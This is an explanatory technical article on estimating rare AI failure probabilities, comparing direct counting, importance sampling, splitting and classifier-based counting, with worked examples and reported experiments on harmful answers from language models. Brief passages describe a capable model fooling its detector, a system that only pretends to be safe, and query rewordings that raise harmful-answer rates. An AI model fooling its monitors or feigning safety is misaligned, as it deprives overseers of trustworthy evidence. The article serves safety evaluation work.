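# Sampling error and bias in estimating failure probabilities with classifiers

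## Failure probabilities, classifiers and the two kinds of error

A failure probability, written θ, is the chance that a system fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Reliability engineers estimate failure probabilities for structures and power grids, and people who evaluate AI systems want them too, because some failures are bad enough that even a small chance of one matters. θ depends on the distribution as much as on the system. The same assistant might fail on one in a million ordinary requests but on one in ten requests that an attacker has tuned.

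The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes a toy scenario in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. An AI engineering assistant M receives a project description x, drawn from a distribution D, and suggests an action M(x). A detector C examines each action and outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. The Center wants to estimate the probability that C outputs 1, and assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe.

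An evaluator wants to know how often a system fails but observes only how often the detector flags an output, and these rates differ when the detector is imperfect. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector made of a team of language models that investigate each output, and acknowledges that it would be imperfect even with very good engineering. A model more capable than its detector might find ways to fool it.

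A classifier is any learned rule that flags or scores cases as failures. The detector is one example. Others are a language model acting as a judge and a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations. Two rates describe a classifier that gives yes-or-no flags. Its recall, τ, is the share of true failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate, φ, is the share of non-failures that it flags. Somebody has to check cases properly to learn either rate or whether a particular flag is right. Each check produces a verified label, which is a yes-or-no answer, taken as correct, to whether the case is a failure. Checking takes skilled people time, so there are usually few verified labels.

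### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The simplest estimator of θ is the fraction of failures among n inputs drawn at random from D, each with a verified label. Pham and Gorodetsky (2021), in *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators*, write the failure probability as the average of an indicator, a variable equal to 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise. Estimating θ is therefore a case of estimating an average.

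A different draw of n inputs would have given a different fraction. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, with fresh inputs each time. The estimates scatter around an average of their own. The estimator's bias is the difference between that average and the true θ, and its variance is the average squared scatter around that average. With θ̂ for the estimate and E for the average over repetitions,

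bias = E[θ̂] − θ

variance = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

Direct counting has no bias. A single yes-or-no label has variance σ² = θ(1 − θ), and averaging n independent labels divides this by n. The typical error is the square root, σ/√n, so the estimator's convergence rate is n^(−1/2). This is slow, since one more decimal digit of accuracy requires 100 times as many samples, as Pham and Gorodetsky note. The Alignment Research Center uses the same law as the benchmark for its own methods, stating that 1/ε² random samples reduce the expected squared error to ε² times the variance of a single output.

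Mean squared error, the average of (θ̂ − θ)², puts bias and variance on one scale. To see how, write m for E[θ̂] and split the error at m:

θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(θ̂ − θ)² = (θ̂ − m)² + 2(θ̂ − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

Now average over the repetitions. The term (θ̂ − m)² becomes the variance. In the cross term, m − θ is a constant and θ̂ − m averages to zero by the definition of m, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is the squared bias:

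mean squared error = bias² + variance

*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) calls the squared bias systematic error and the variance random error. The mean squared error is the sum of these two terms for any estimator with a finite variance, whether or not failures are rare.

Accepting some bias can be worthwhile, because a biased estimator with little scatter can have a lower total error than an unbiased one with a lot. *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) makes this point about limited computation, and *Austerity in MCMC Land* (2013) gives an example. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from complicated distributions, normally uses every data point to decide whether to accept or reject a step. Using only a subset introduces bias, but each step takes less computation, so the algorithm can take more steps in the same time. The paper reports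 that the resulting drop in variance more than made up for the bias. Using a classifier involves a similar tradeoff, because it will misjudge some cases but can judge far more of them than people could check for the same money.

### Where the two errors cross

Suppose an estimator has a fixed bias b and a variance of σ²/n. Its mean squared error is b² + σ²/n. The two parts are equal when

n* = σ²/b²

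Suppose θ = 0.001 and the estimator has the same variance as direct counting but is 10% too high on average, perhaps because its cases are slightly harder than those in deployment. Then b = 0.0001, σ² = 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999 and b² = 0.00000001, so n* is 99,900.

| Cases (n) | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | Share of mean squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 1% |
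| 10,000 | 0.00032 | 0.00033 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00010 | 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00010 | 99% |

At 1,000 cases, removing the bias would barely reduce the error. Past 100,000 cases, the bias contributes more to the error than sampling does. Increasing the sample from 100,000 cases to ten million reduces the error only from 0.00014 to 0.00010, and adding more cases of the same kind does not lower it further. This remaining error is called the bias floor.

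The figure of 100,000 is also about the number of runs that direct sampling needs to estimate a failure probability of 10^−3 with a standard deviation of 10^−4, as Sorokin and Rao (2023) calculate in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*. At ten minutes per simulation, those runs would take roughly two years of serial computing. The two figures match because n* is the sample size at which the standard deviation equals b. Since n* is inversely proportional to b², halving the bias quadruples n*.

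*Distributed Inference for Linear Support Vector Machine* (2018) shows a floor of this kind in a numerical experiment. A linear support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. One method tested splits the data into batches, fits each batch separately and averages the fits. With the batch size fixed, its variance fell as the total sample grew, but its squared bias did not. In such a case, a confidence interval built from the variance alone would narrow around the wrong value.

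### When the bias shrinks too

Bias need not stay fixed. Let it shrink as c·n^(−β), where c is a constant and β ≥ 0. The mean squared error becomes

c²·n^(−2β) + σ²/n

and for large n the term that falls more slowly makes up nearly all of it. After taking the square root, the error shrinks at the slower of n^(−β) and n^(−1/2).

At a given sample size, an estimate is variance-limited when most of its error is random sampling error, and bias-limited when most of its error is systematic. A bias-limited estimate improves only as fast as its bias shrinks. As the sample grows, the exponent β determines which kind of error dominates. The estimate ends up variance-limited if β is above 1/2 and bias-limited if β is below 1/2. If β = 0, the bias stays fixed and sets a floor on the error. If β is exactly 1/2, both errors shrink at the same rate, and which one dominates depends on their sizes, c and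 σ.

For β below 1/2 and c smaller than σ, the crossover moves to n* = (σ²/c²)^(1/(1 − 2β)). With θ = 0.001 again, c = 0.001 and β = 1/4, this is about a million cases. Cutting the error tenfold requires about 100 times the data when n is well below a million, as in direct counting, and about 10,000 times the data when n is well above it.

In work on neural scaling laws, "variance-limited" has a different meaning. It describes a regime in which the gap between a network's test loss and its infinite-data or infinite-width limit is proportional to 1/x, where x is the amount of data or the width. This usage comes from Bahri, Dyer and colleagues' *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also uses it.

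Training usually includes regularisation, which limits a model's complexity to keep it from fitting noise but also biases the fitted function. According to *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), the error of such a function typically shrinks as a power of n, but more slowly than n^(−1/2). *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects in Panel Data with Endogeneity* (2026) concludes that a plug-in estimate, which uses a learned model's outputs in place of the unknown truth, is therefore also biased, and that its error does not shrink at n^(−1/2). Both papers concern causal effects in econometrics, and the typical rate is not proven for failure classifiers, but there is no obvious reason to expect a classifier trained on a handful of rare failures to do better.

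### Three sample sizes

In that last result, n is the number of cases used to train the learner, whereas in direct counting it is the number of verified labels used for the estimate. People often confuse these two numbers with each other and with a third.

From here on, n is the number of verified labels used in the estimate, and N is the number of unlabelled inputs, which are cases where the evaluator has run the classifier but has no verified label. Increasing n reduces the sampling error in whatever the evaluator measures with labels, whether that is θ itself or the classifier's recall. Increasing N reduces the sampling error in how often the classifier flags. The classifier's training cases, which are separate from both groups, affect how good the classifier is and therefore the systematic error of any estimate that relies on it uncorrected.

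Unlabelled inputs, verified labels and classifier training reduce different errors, so more of one does not make up for a shortage of another. If a classifier flags about one input in a hundred, ten million unlabelled inputs determine its flag rate to within roughly 0.00003, but they give no information about which flags are correct. Training the classifier better does not reduce the noise in a recall estimate based on 20 verified failures.

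Engineers face the same problem under different names. Sorokin and Rao use a limited number of computationally intensive simulations to fit a surrogate, a statistical approximation fast enough to evaluate at as many points as one likes. Extra evaluations make the estimate of the surrogate's own failure probability more precise, but they don't correct the surrogate where it mispredicts the simulation's result. Pham and Gorodetsky combine a small number of runs of a slow, accurate model with many runs of faster ones, and their method also needs the accurate runs to estimate the quantity of interest.

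*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects in Panel Data with Endogeneity* identifies a separate overfitting bias that arises when the same labels are used to train a classifier and to estimate with it. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* avoids this bias by fitting the learner on an auxiliary sample and estimating on the main one. Sorokin and Rao report the same constraint in importance sampling, which draws cases from a distribution where failures are common and reweights them to the original one. These schemes typically need one set of simulations to build the new distribution and another to make the estimate. An evaluator with 1,000 verified labels who uses 600 for training therefore has n = 400 for the estimate.

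### Why rare failures call for relative error

An error of 0.0001 in estimating the failure probability θ is a tenth of θ when θ is 0.001, but ten times θ when θ is 0.00001.

An estimator that always returns zero has no variance and a bias of −θ, so its mean squared error is θ², or one in a million for θ = 0.001. Direct counting has a mean squared error of θ(1 − θ)/n, which is below θ² only when n exceeds (1 − θ)/θ, here 999. With 500 verified labels, the estimator that always returns zero therefore has a lower mean squared error than direct counting, even though it gives the same estimate for safe and dangerous systems.

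Relative error, the error divided by the true failure probability, removes this absurdity: always answering zero has a relative error of 100% at every θ. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) measures error against the size of the probability for this reason. The decomposition carries over. Dividing by θ² gives

relative mean squared error = (b/θ)² + σ²/(nθ²)

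which is the split into relative bias and relative variance that *Splitting Algorithms for Rare Events of Semimartingale Reflecting Brownian motions* (2019) uses. The crossover n* stays where it was, because the division scales both terms equally. But the formula shows that rarity can push n* either way. Hold b at 0.0001 while θ falls to 0.00001, and n* drops from 100,000 to about 1,000. Hold the bias at a tenth of θ instead, and n* rises to about ten million. So a good deal turns on whether a method's bias is a fixed amount or a fixed share of the failures.

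Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worked with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, where the trouble is acute. When θ is far below 1/n, a direct count is almost always zero, and cannot separate a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Squared error would hardly register the difference either. They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

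p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which depends only on the ratio of the two and equals zero when they agree. An estimate at half the true value scores 0.31 and one at double the true value scores 0.19, so the score penalises underestimates more heavily, a sensible lean where the quantity is a risk. At q = 0 the score is undefined, and Wu and Hilton had to transform the outputs of their methods because many returned zero.

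The acceptable relative error depends on the decision. The Alignment Research Center argues that a system that only pretends to be safe would still slip up much more often than a benign one, so even a rough estimate could tell them apart. An error of a factor of two would probably be acceptable for that purpose, but it would be too large for comparing two releases of the same product.

### A running case

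The methods can be compared using one example, in which a system fails on one input in a thousand (θ = 0.001). A classifier flags 90% of the failures (τ = 0.9) and 1% of the non-failures (φ = 0.01). The evaluator can run the classifier on almost any number of inputs but can get only a few verified labels. In practice θ would be unknown, but fixing it here lets us calculate the error in each estimate.

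Simply averaging this classifier's flags gives a biased estimate of the failure probability, even though most people would call the classifier good. Non-failures outnumber failures by 999 to one, so the 1% of non-failures it wrongly flags affect the average far more than the 90% of failures it catches. Adding more unlabelled inputs will not reduce this bias.

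## Sampling failures directly and by importance sampling

An evaluator can avoid this bias by leaving the classifier out of the estimate and counting failures directly. This takes a great many verified labels, but the evaluator can use the scatter among them to work out how much the estimate would vary on a fresh draw. With a biased sample, there is no way to tell from the data how far the estimate is from the truth. Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about scientific measurement in *Active Measurement*. A scientist can spend a long time tuning a detector and still get a count too uncertain to use, but with enough labels an unbiased estimate can reach any accuracy, even if the model assisting it is imperfect. Importance sampling and splitting are meant to reduce the number of labels needed while keeping the estimate unbiased.

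### What plain counting costs

Dividing the standard error of a direct count, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), by θ gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − θ)/(nθ))

For rare failures, 1 − θ is close to 1 and nθ is the expected number of failures. The relative error is therefore about one over the square root of the number of failures found, and passes do almost nothing to reduce it. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/θ verified labels. For θ = 0.001, Sorokin and Rao calculated that this is 100,000 labels, which would take one person about eight working years at ten minutes per label.

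Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, aim for an estimate within 10% of the true outage probability with 95% confidence. The 10% margin must then cover about two standard errors instead of one, which requires four times as many runs, about 400/θ.

*Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022) points out that the n these formulas require depends on θ, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. One solution is to keep sampling until the k-th failure appears, instead of fixing the number of labels. The number of labels needed to reach each new failure has mean 1/θ and variance (1 − θ)/θ². The total for k failures then has mean k/θ and a relative scatter of √((1 − θ)/k), which is below 1/√k whatever θ is. Stopping at the hundredth failure gives a relative scatter of about 10%,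 whether failures are common or rare. This still takes about 100/θ labels on average, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess θ beforehand.

A formal guarantee can require far more samples than this. In *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014), the number of samples expected to be needed for a relative error ε grows as 1/(θε²), but an algorithm built on Hoeffding's inequality needed a number growing as 1/(θε)². At θ = 0.001, that is a thousand times as many. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it doesn't take advantage of the low variance of the results when failures are rare.

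### When no failures turn up

If all n labels are passes, the estimate is zero and so is its estimated standard error, which would be absurd to report. An upper limit is more useful. The probability of n passes in a row is (1 − θ)^n. Setting it to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n·ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is about −θ, so the limit is θ ≈ 3/n. A system that failed more often than this would produce n samples without a failure less than 5% of the time.

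With 300 labels in the running case, an evaluator would see no failures about 74% of the time, and could then claim only that θ is below 1%, ten times its true value. Showing that θ is below one in a million takes three million labels with no failures. Even that rate may not be reassuring. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, which would mean 2,500 failures a day at a rate of one in a million.

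### Why no formula does much better

With the same n labels, a different formula could improve on this estimate by at most a constant factor. The standard argument compares two systems, one that fails with probability θ and another that fails with probability θ + δ. An estimator that was reliably within δ/2 of the truth could be used to tell them apart. So if n labels are not enough to tell them apart, no estimator based on n labels is that accurate.

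The chi-squared divergence measures how different the two systems look after one result. It adds up, over the two outcomes, the squared difference in probability divided by the probability:

δ²/θ + δ²/(1 − θ) = δ²/(θ(1 − θ))

This is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure that adds up over independent results. After n results the Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore at most nδ²/(θ(1 − θ)). Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the two systems' probabilities for any set of results:

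TV ≤ √(nδ²/(2θ(1 − θ)))

When nδ²/θ is small, this distance is also small, and the two systems produce nearly the same results. Any rule for guessing which system was tested can mistake either one for the other, and the two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV. If δ = √(θ(1 − θ)/(2n)), the distance is at most 1/2, so at least one of the error rates is 1/4 or more. Any estimator therefore misses by at least δ/2 at least a quarter of the time on one of the two systems. For rare failures, δ/2 is about 0.35·√(θ/n), and the plain fraction already has a standard error of √(θ/n).

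The argument uses two systems because an estimator that always returns 0.001 is exactly right for a system with that failure probability and wrong for any other. With 1,000 labels and θ = 0.001, δ is about 0.0007. The evaluator would then expect 1 failure from one system and 1.7 from the other, and no calculation on the results can reliably tell the two systems apart.

### Importance sampling

The bound applies to estimators that use only n independent pass-or-fail results from the original distribution. An evaluator who can choose which inputs to test has more information.

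Write p(x) for the probability of a case x under the original distribution, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. In importance sampling the evaluator draws from the proposal q, where failures are more common. Each case gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the average of w(x)h(x) over the n draws. Its expected value is

Σ q(x)·(p(x)/q(x))·h(x) = Σ p(x)h(x) = θ

The q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation requires q(x) to be above zero for every failure that can occur under p. The variance is

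(1/n)·[Σ p(x)²h(x)/q(x) − θ²]

The best proposal is q(x) = p(x)h(x)/θ, which draws only failures, in their original proportions. Substituting it makes the sum θ² and the variance zero, because every draw has weight θ, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, since it requires knowing θ and every failure, but it shows that a good proposal makes failures common and keeps their relative frequencies.

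If a system has failure probability θ = 0.0001 and half the draws from the proposal are failures, each with the same weight w, then w/2 must equal 0.0001, because non-failures count as zero. The weight is therefore 0.0002. The variance of the estimate is 0.0002² × 0.25/n, which equals θ²/n, so the relative standard error is 1/√n. One hundred samples give a relative standard error of 10%, while plain counting needs about a million samples for the same accuracy.

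More generally, if a proposal fails with probability r and its failures have equal weights, the relative standard error is √((1 − r)/(nr)). This is the plain-counting formula with r in place of θ. Importance sampling lowers the constant, but the error still shrinks as n^(−1/2). A relative standard error of 1% takes 10,000 samples with the proposal above and 100 million without it.

Equal weights are hard to get. If the weights on the failures have a standard deviation of v times their mean, the relative variance becomes

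((1 + v²)/r − 1)/n

With r = 1/2 and v = 3, the evaluator needs 1,900 samples for 10% instead of 100. For language models, the problem gets worse as responses get longer. The weight of a whole response is the product of one ratio for each token, the word or word fragment the model writes at each step. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that modest mismatches at single steps can build up over a long output. A mismatch of 1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

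### A failure mode that the proposal misses

For the estimate to be unbiased, the proposal must also cover every way the system can fail. Suppose the system above fails in two unrelated ways, which account for 70% and 30% of the failure probability, and the proposal produces only the more common one. The estimate then converges to 0.7θ, or 0.00007. With 10,000 samples, half of them failures with equal weights, its standard error is 1% of that value. The evaluator would report 0.00007 ± 0.0000007, which is about 43 standard errors below the true value of 0.0001.

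The bias is 0.3θ and the variance is (0.7θ)²/n. The squared bias equals the variance at n = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, so from six samples on, bias contributes more to the mean squared error than variance does.

If the proposal samples the missing mode only very rarely, the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average over many runs, but most runs still come out too low. Suppose the proposal draws the second mode once in a million samples. Each failure from that mode then has a weight of 0.00003/0.000001 = 30. In 99 out of 100 runs of 10,000 samples, no such failure appears, and the estimate is again close to 0.00007. In the remaining run, one appears and adds 30/10,000 = 0.003, making the estimate about 30 times too high.

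Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. They track how uneven the weights are while they tune their proposal. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot detect a mode that was never sampled, because it uses only the weights of cases already drawn. Iyanda and Arief similarly argue that someone has to certify that a learned proposal covers the set of failures.

If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, q(x) is at least p(x)/10 and no weight can exceed 10. This rules out the most extreme overestimates but does little to find the missing second mode, which still turns up only about once in 330,000 draws.

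### Harmful answers from five language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five openly available language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around the refusals. The failure probability for each query is the chance that the model's randomly generated answer is harmful. As the proposal, they used an altered copy of the model that fails more often.

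They first sampled 10,000 answers per query from each unaltered model. Evaluations often use a single answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. The table shows how much that leaves out.

| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
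| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with these large direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues say 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 0.0001. They found the same advantage in two smaller tests, on flattery and on invented facts, and the advantage was greater when the behaviour was rarer. A more heavily altered copy fails more often, but its answers also differ more from the original's, and the weights become more uneven.

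The reference, with 10,000 samples, is too small to test the claim about a failure probability of 0.0001. At that probability, it would contain one failure on average, so its estimate would have a relative standard error of 100%. If it contains exactly one failure, a 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is less reliable for very rare harm.

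They also left out queries whose reference was zero. When the true probability is 0.0001, about 37% of references are zero, and the rest average about 0.00016 because each includes at least one failure. A perfectly accurate importance sampling estimate would therefore tend to look too low. When the true probability is 0.00001, any nonzero reference is at least ten times too high. Pooling hundreds of queries averages out the noise in the references but does not remove this bias.

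The comparison is convincing at probabilities around 0.01, where the reference contains about 100 failures, but direct sampling already works quite well there. The factor of 10 to 20 comes from comparing 500 or 1,000 samples with 10,000. The gain may well be larger at lower probabilities, but this experiment could not measure it.

A different part of the work gives better support for the low estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times and estimated the failure probability of every version. For one query put to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 9.3 × 10^−7 for the original wording to 0.19 for the worst rewording. They then sampled 100 answers directly from the unaltered models for a subset of 100 queries. With Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of the queries produced a harmful answer in their worst rewording, compared with 11% in the original. The estimates therefore identify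 the riskier wordings, but the failure probability for one wording is a poor guide to the probability over everything users might type.

An answer counted as harmful if a judge model gave it a score of at least 0.75, so these experiments estimate how often the judge flags an answer. Because the same judge scored both the samples and the reference, agreement between them is not evidence that the judge was right.

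### Checking against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues criticise the reliance on model-based raters and describe how hard it is to verify accuracy for very rare events. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether particular tokens appear in the output. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^−9, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They too used an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution.

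For token events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, including the work of preparing the proposal. Its estimates were still imprecise. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than 10^−7, the error stayed within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16 in either direction) in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events.

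This is much firmer evidence that importance sampling can work at very low probabilities. But the event is the appearance of a token, which is easy to define and check and is not catastrophic. Harmful behaviour may take many more forms, which would make a proposal more likely to miss some. Wu and Hilton's tests also used single tokens with known probabilities, but the randomness in those tests was in the input.

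### A framework from statistical physics

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general procedure, borrowed largely from physics. An investigator picks a measurable property of the output, defines the rare event as an extreme value of that property, estimates how often such values occur, and then studies examples of them.

They tried it on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to find out how often the model writes text that is hard to read. They measured readability with a formula based on word and sentence length, so no judge was involved. All the outputs were 100-token continuations of one opening line.

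Dorman and colleagues generated 4.2 million continuations for direct sampling. For importance sampling, they started from one continuation, cut it at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured extreme readability scores. Repeating this step many times gives a chain of texts in which hard-to-read ones are common. They ran chains with ten strengths of this preference, added 200,000 ordinary continuations, and reweighted all the samples to match the model's own distribution. Both approaches generated roughly the same number of tokens, but the reweighted samples gave estimates for probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach.

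Dorman and colleagues found bias as well as variance in their estimates. A chain that begins in ordinary text takes time to settle into its target distribution, and until it does, its average is biased. They compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from the first half of each. The change was often about as large as the statistical uncertainty. In the extreme tails, some estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they claim only that the order of magnitude is probably right. They conclude that longer chains would help more than additional ones, because additional chains reduce only the variance, while longer chains also reduce the bias.

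Many of the least readable texts were a syllable repeated dozens of times rather than difficult prose, and the model gave some of them a high probability. The estimate therefore did not measure the rate of sophisticated writing.

Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events and got no hits on those with verified probabilities below about 10^−5. They attribute this to the chain making local changes, which makes isolated kinds of failure hard to reach. The method competes with their own, which is a reason for caution, but their explanation is consistent with the problem of missed failure modes.

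### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. It needs a severity score that rises as a case gets closer to failing. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ be the sets of cases above four increasing thresholds, with A₄ the failures themselves. Each set lies inside the one before, so

θ = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₂) × P(A₄ given A₃)

The evaluator samples ordinary cases to estimate P(A₁), keeps those in A₁, generates more like them within A₁ to estimate the next factor, and so on. If there are four factors of 0.1 each, θ is 0.0001, but the evaluator never has to estimate a probability smaller than 0.1 directly.

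With m independent samples at a stage, the relative variance of a factor of 0.1 is 0.9/(0.1·m) = 9/m. For small errors, the relative variances of the four factors add up to 36/m. A relative error of 10% therefore requires m = 3,600, or 14,400 samples in total, compared with a million for plain counting. Under the same assumptions, θ = 10^−8 takes eight stages and about 58,000 samples, while plain counting would take ten billion. The total number of samples grows with the square of the number of stages, whereas for plain counting it grows in proportion to 1/θ. In practice, more samples are needed because the cases generated within a stage usually resemble one another.

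Engineers have long used a version of splitting called subset simulation to assess structural reliability (*SCARCE*, 2026). Researchers have recently applied splitting to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation to search over prompts, collecting examples at each level of severity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies an adaptive form of splitting to a model's internal activations.

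The score is the weak point because many failures are all or nothing, such as an agent deleting important data, and a score that stays at zero until the moment of failure gives no guidance. The ideal score for a partly written output would be the probability that it ends in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that computing this probability means summing over every possible continuation. The smaller of their models has about 10^47 possible sequences of only ten tokens. Before the first token, the ideal score is θ, so being able to compute it would make sampling unnecessary.

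Splitting can also miss failure modes when a system fails in several separate ways, because the samples at the intermediate stages can get stuck near one of them. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) identify this as a cause of inaccurate estimates and address it by choosing the intermediate sets so that samples survive in several directions.

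Liu and colleagues use a related method, the weighted ensemble, that samples only from the original language model. It generates a fixed number of weighted responses in parallel, pausing at set points to group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, based on signals from inside the model. Groups that seem more likely to fail get more copies and common groups get fewer, while each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if two partial responses with a combined weight of 0.01 become 50 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0002.

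Because the group totals never change, the final estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and a poor grouping only adds variance. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the error still shrinks as one over the square root of the number of responses. As with importance sampling, only the constant improves. An evaluator who later changes the definition of failure can reuse the same responses for an unbiased estimate, whereas an importance-sampling proposal tuned to the old definition might miss failures that count under the new one.

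### Choosing which cases to label

These methods mostly reduce the number of model runs. When verified labels are the scarce resource, an evaluator can use importance sampling, guided by a classifier, to choose which cases people should check. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube, which has done this for years, samples videos for human review to estimate the share that break its rules.

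Hamilton and colleagues' active measurement applies importance sampling repeatedly. A model predicts the value of every unlabelled case, and the method draws the next case for a person to label with probability proportional to its prediction. Dividing the label by that probability gives an unbiased estimate of the total over the unlabelled cases, to which they add the labels already known. The model then learns from the new label before the next draw. Errors in the predictions affect only the variance, provided every case that might contribute to the total has some chance of selection, and predictions exactly proportional to the true values would reduce the variance to zero. In a photograph of a large flock of birds, 50 labelled tiles gave an estimate of 11,977 ± 1,076 birds, and the true count was 12,486. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) instead uses the predictions as a control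 variate, which removes part of the noise, and selects the cases separately.

The gain from importance sampling depends heavily on what the classifier misses. In the running example, the classifier flags about 1.1% of inputs, and 8.3% of those are real failures. An evaluator can label samples from both the flagged and unflagged groups, then weight each group back to its true size. The variance is lowest when about 24% of the labels come from the flagged group. A relative error of 10% then takes about 17,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for direct sampling. The reduction is only sixfold because a tenth of the failures are scattered among the 99% of inputs that the classifier didn't flag, and each of these failures that is sampled gets 29 times the weight of a flagged one.

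If only flagged cases are labelled, the estimate converges to 0.9θ, and past about 900 labels bias contributes more to its error than variance does. At 900 labels its root mean squared error is still only 14% of θ, against 43% for the unbiased design, and it remains lower until about 16,000 labels. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, made a similar choice when they estimated the accuracy of image classifiers on categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data. They labelled only the highest-scoring images, accepting a slight bias for a much larger reduction in variance. With fewer than 300 labels, their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods.

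For an evaluator with a small budget, this is a reason not to insist on an unbiased estimate. But the 10% bias is known here only because the running case fixes the recall at 0.9. An evaluator can't tell from labels on flagged cases alone whether the classifier catches 90% of the failures or 40%.

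## Averaging a classifier's outputs

Classify-and-count takes the fewest resources of the estimation methods because it needs no new verified labels. An evaluator runs the classifier on a large sample of inputs and reports the share it flags. Probes suit this method well because they reuse activations the network has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this efficiency as central to recent proposals for monitoring misuse with little compute.

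The saving can be large. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that estimates how many records in a database meet a criterion written in plain language. Its classifier scores a sample of at most 1,000 records, and a typical estimate takes 2.5 seconds. Checking every record in a set of more than 500,000, with a language-model judge reading the promising ones, would cost about 1,100 times as much. At the lower price, an evaluator can afford to score millions of inputs, which nearly eliminates the sampling error.

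### What the flagged rate measures

A flagged input is either a failure that the classifier caught, which has probability θτ, or a non-failure that it wrongly flagged, which has probability (1 − θ)φ. The flagged rate p is the sum:

p = θτ + (1 − θ)φ

In the running case this is 0.0009 + 0.00999 = 0.01089, nearly eleven times the true failure probability. Subtracting θ gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)φ − θ(1 − τ)

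The bias is the rate of false alarms minus the rate of missed failures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. The raw rate is also unbiased if the two kinds of error cancel, but that happens at only one value of θ. In the running case, they would cancel only if φ were about 0.0001, a hundredth of its actual value.

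The variance of the flagged rate over N inputs is p(1 − p)/N. Setting it equal to the squared bias gives

N = 0.01077/0.00989² ≈ 110

After about 110 inputs, bias contributes more to the error than sampling does. With ten million inputs, the evaluator would report 0.01089 ± 0.00006, and the true probability would be 300 standard errors below the estimate. Reporting zero without testing any inputs would give a tenth of the error. Estimating the probability directly from eleven verified labels would also give a lower root mean squared error, even though the estimate would nearly always be zero.

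The size of the overcount follows from two familiar measures. Precision, the share of flags that are right, equals θτ/p, so

p/θ = τ/precision

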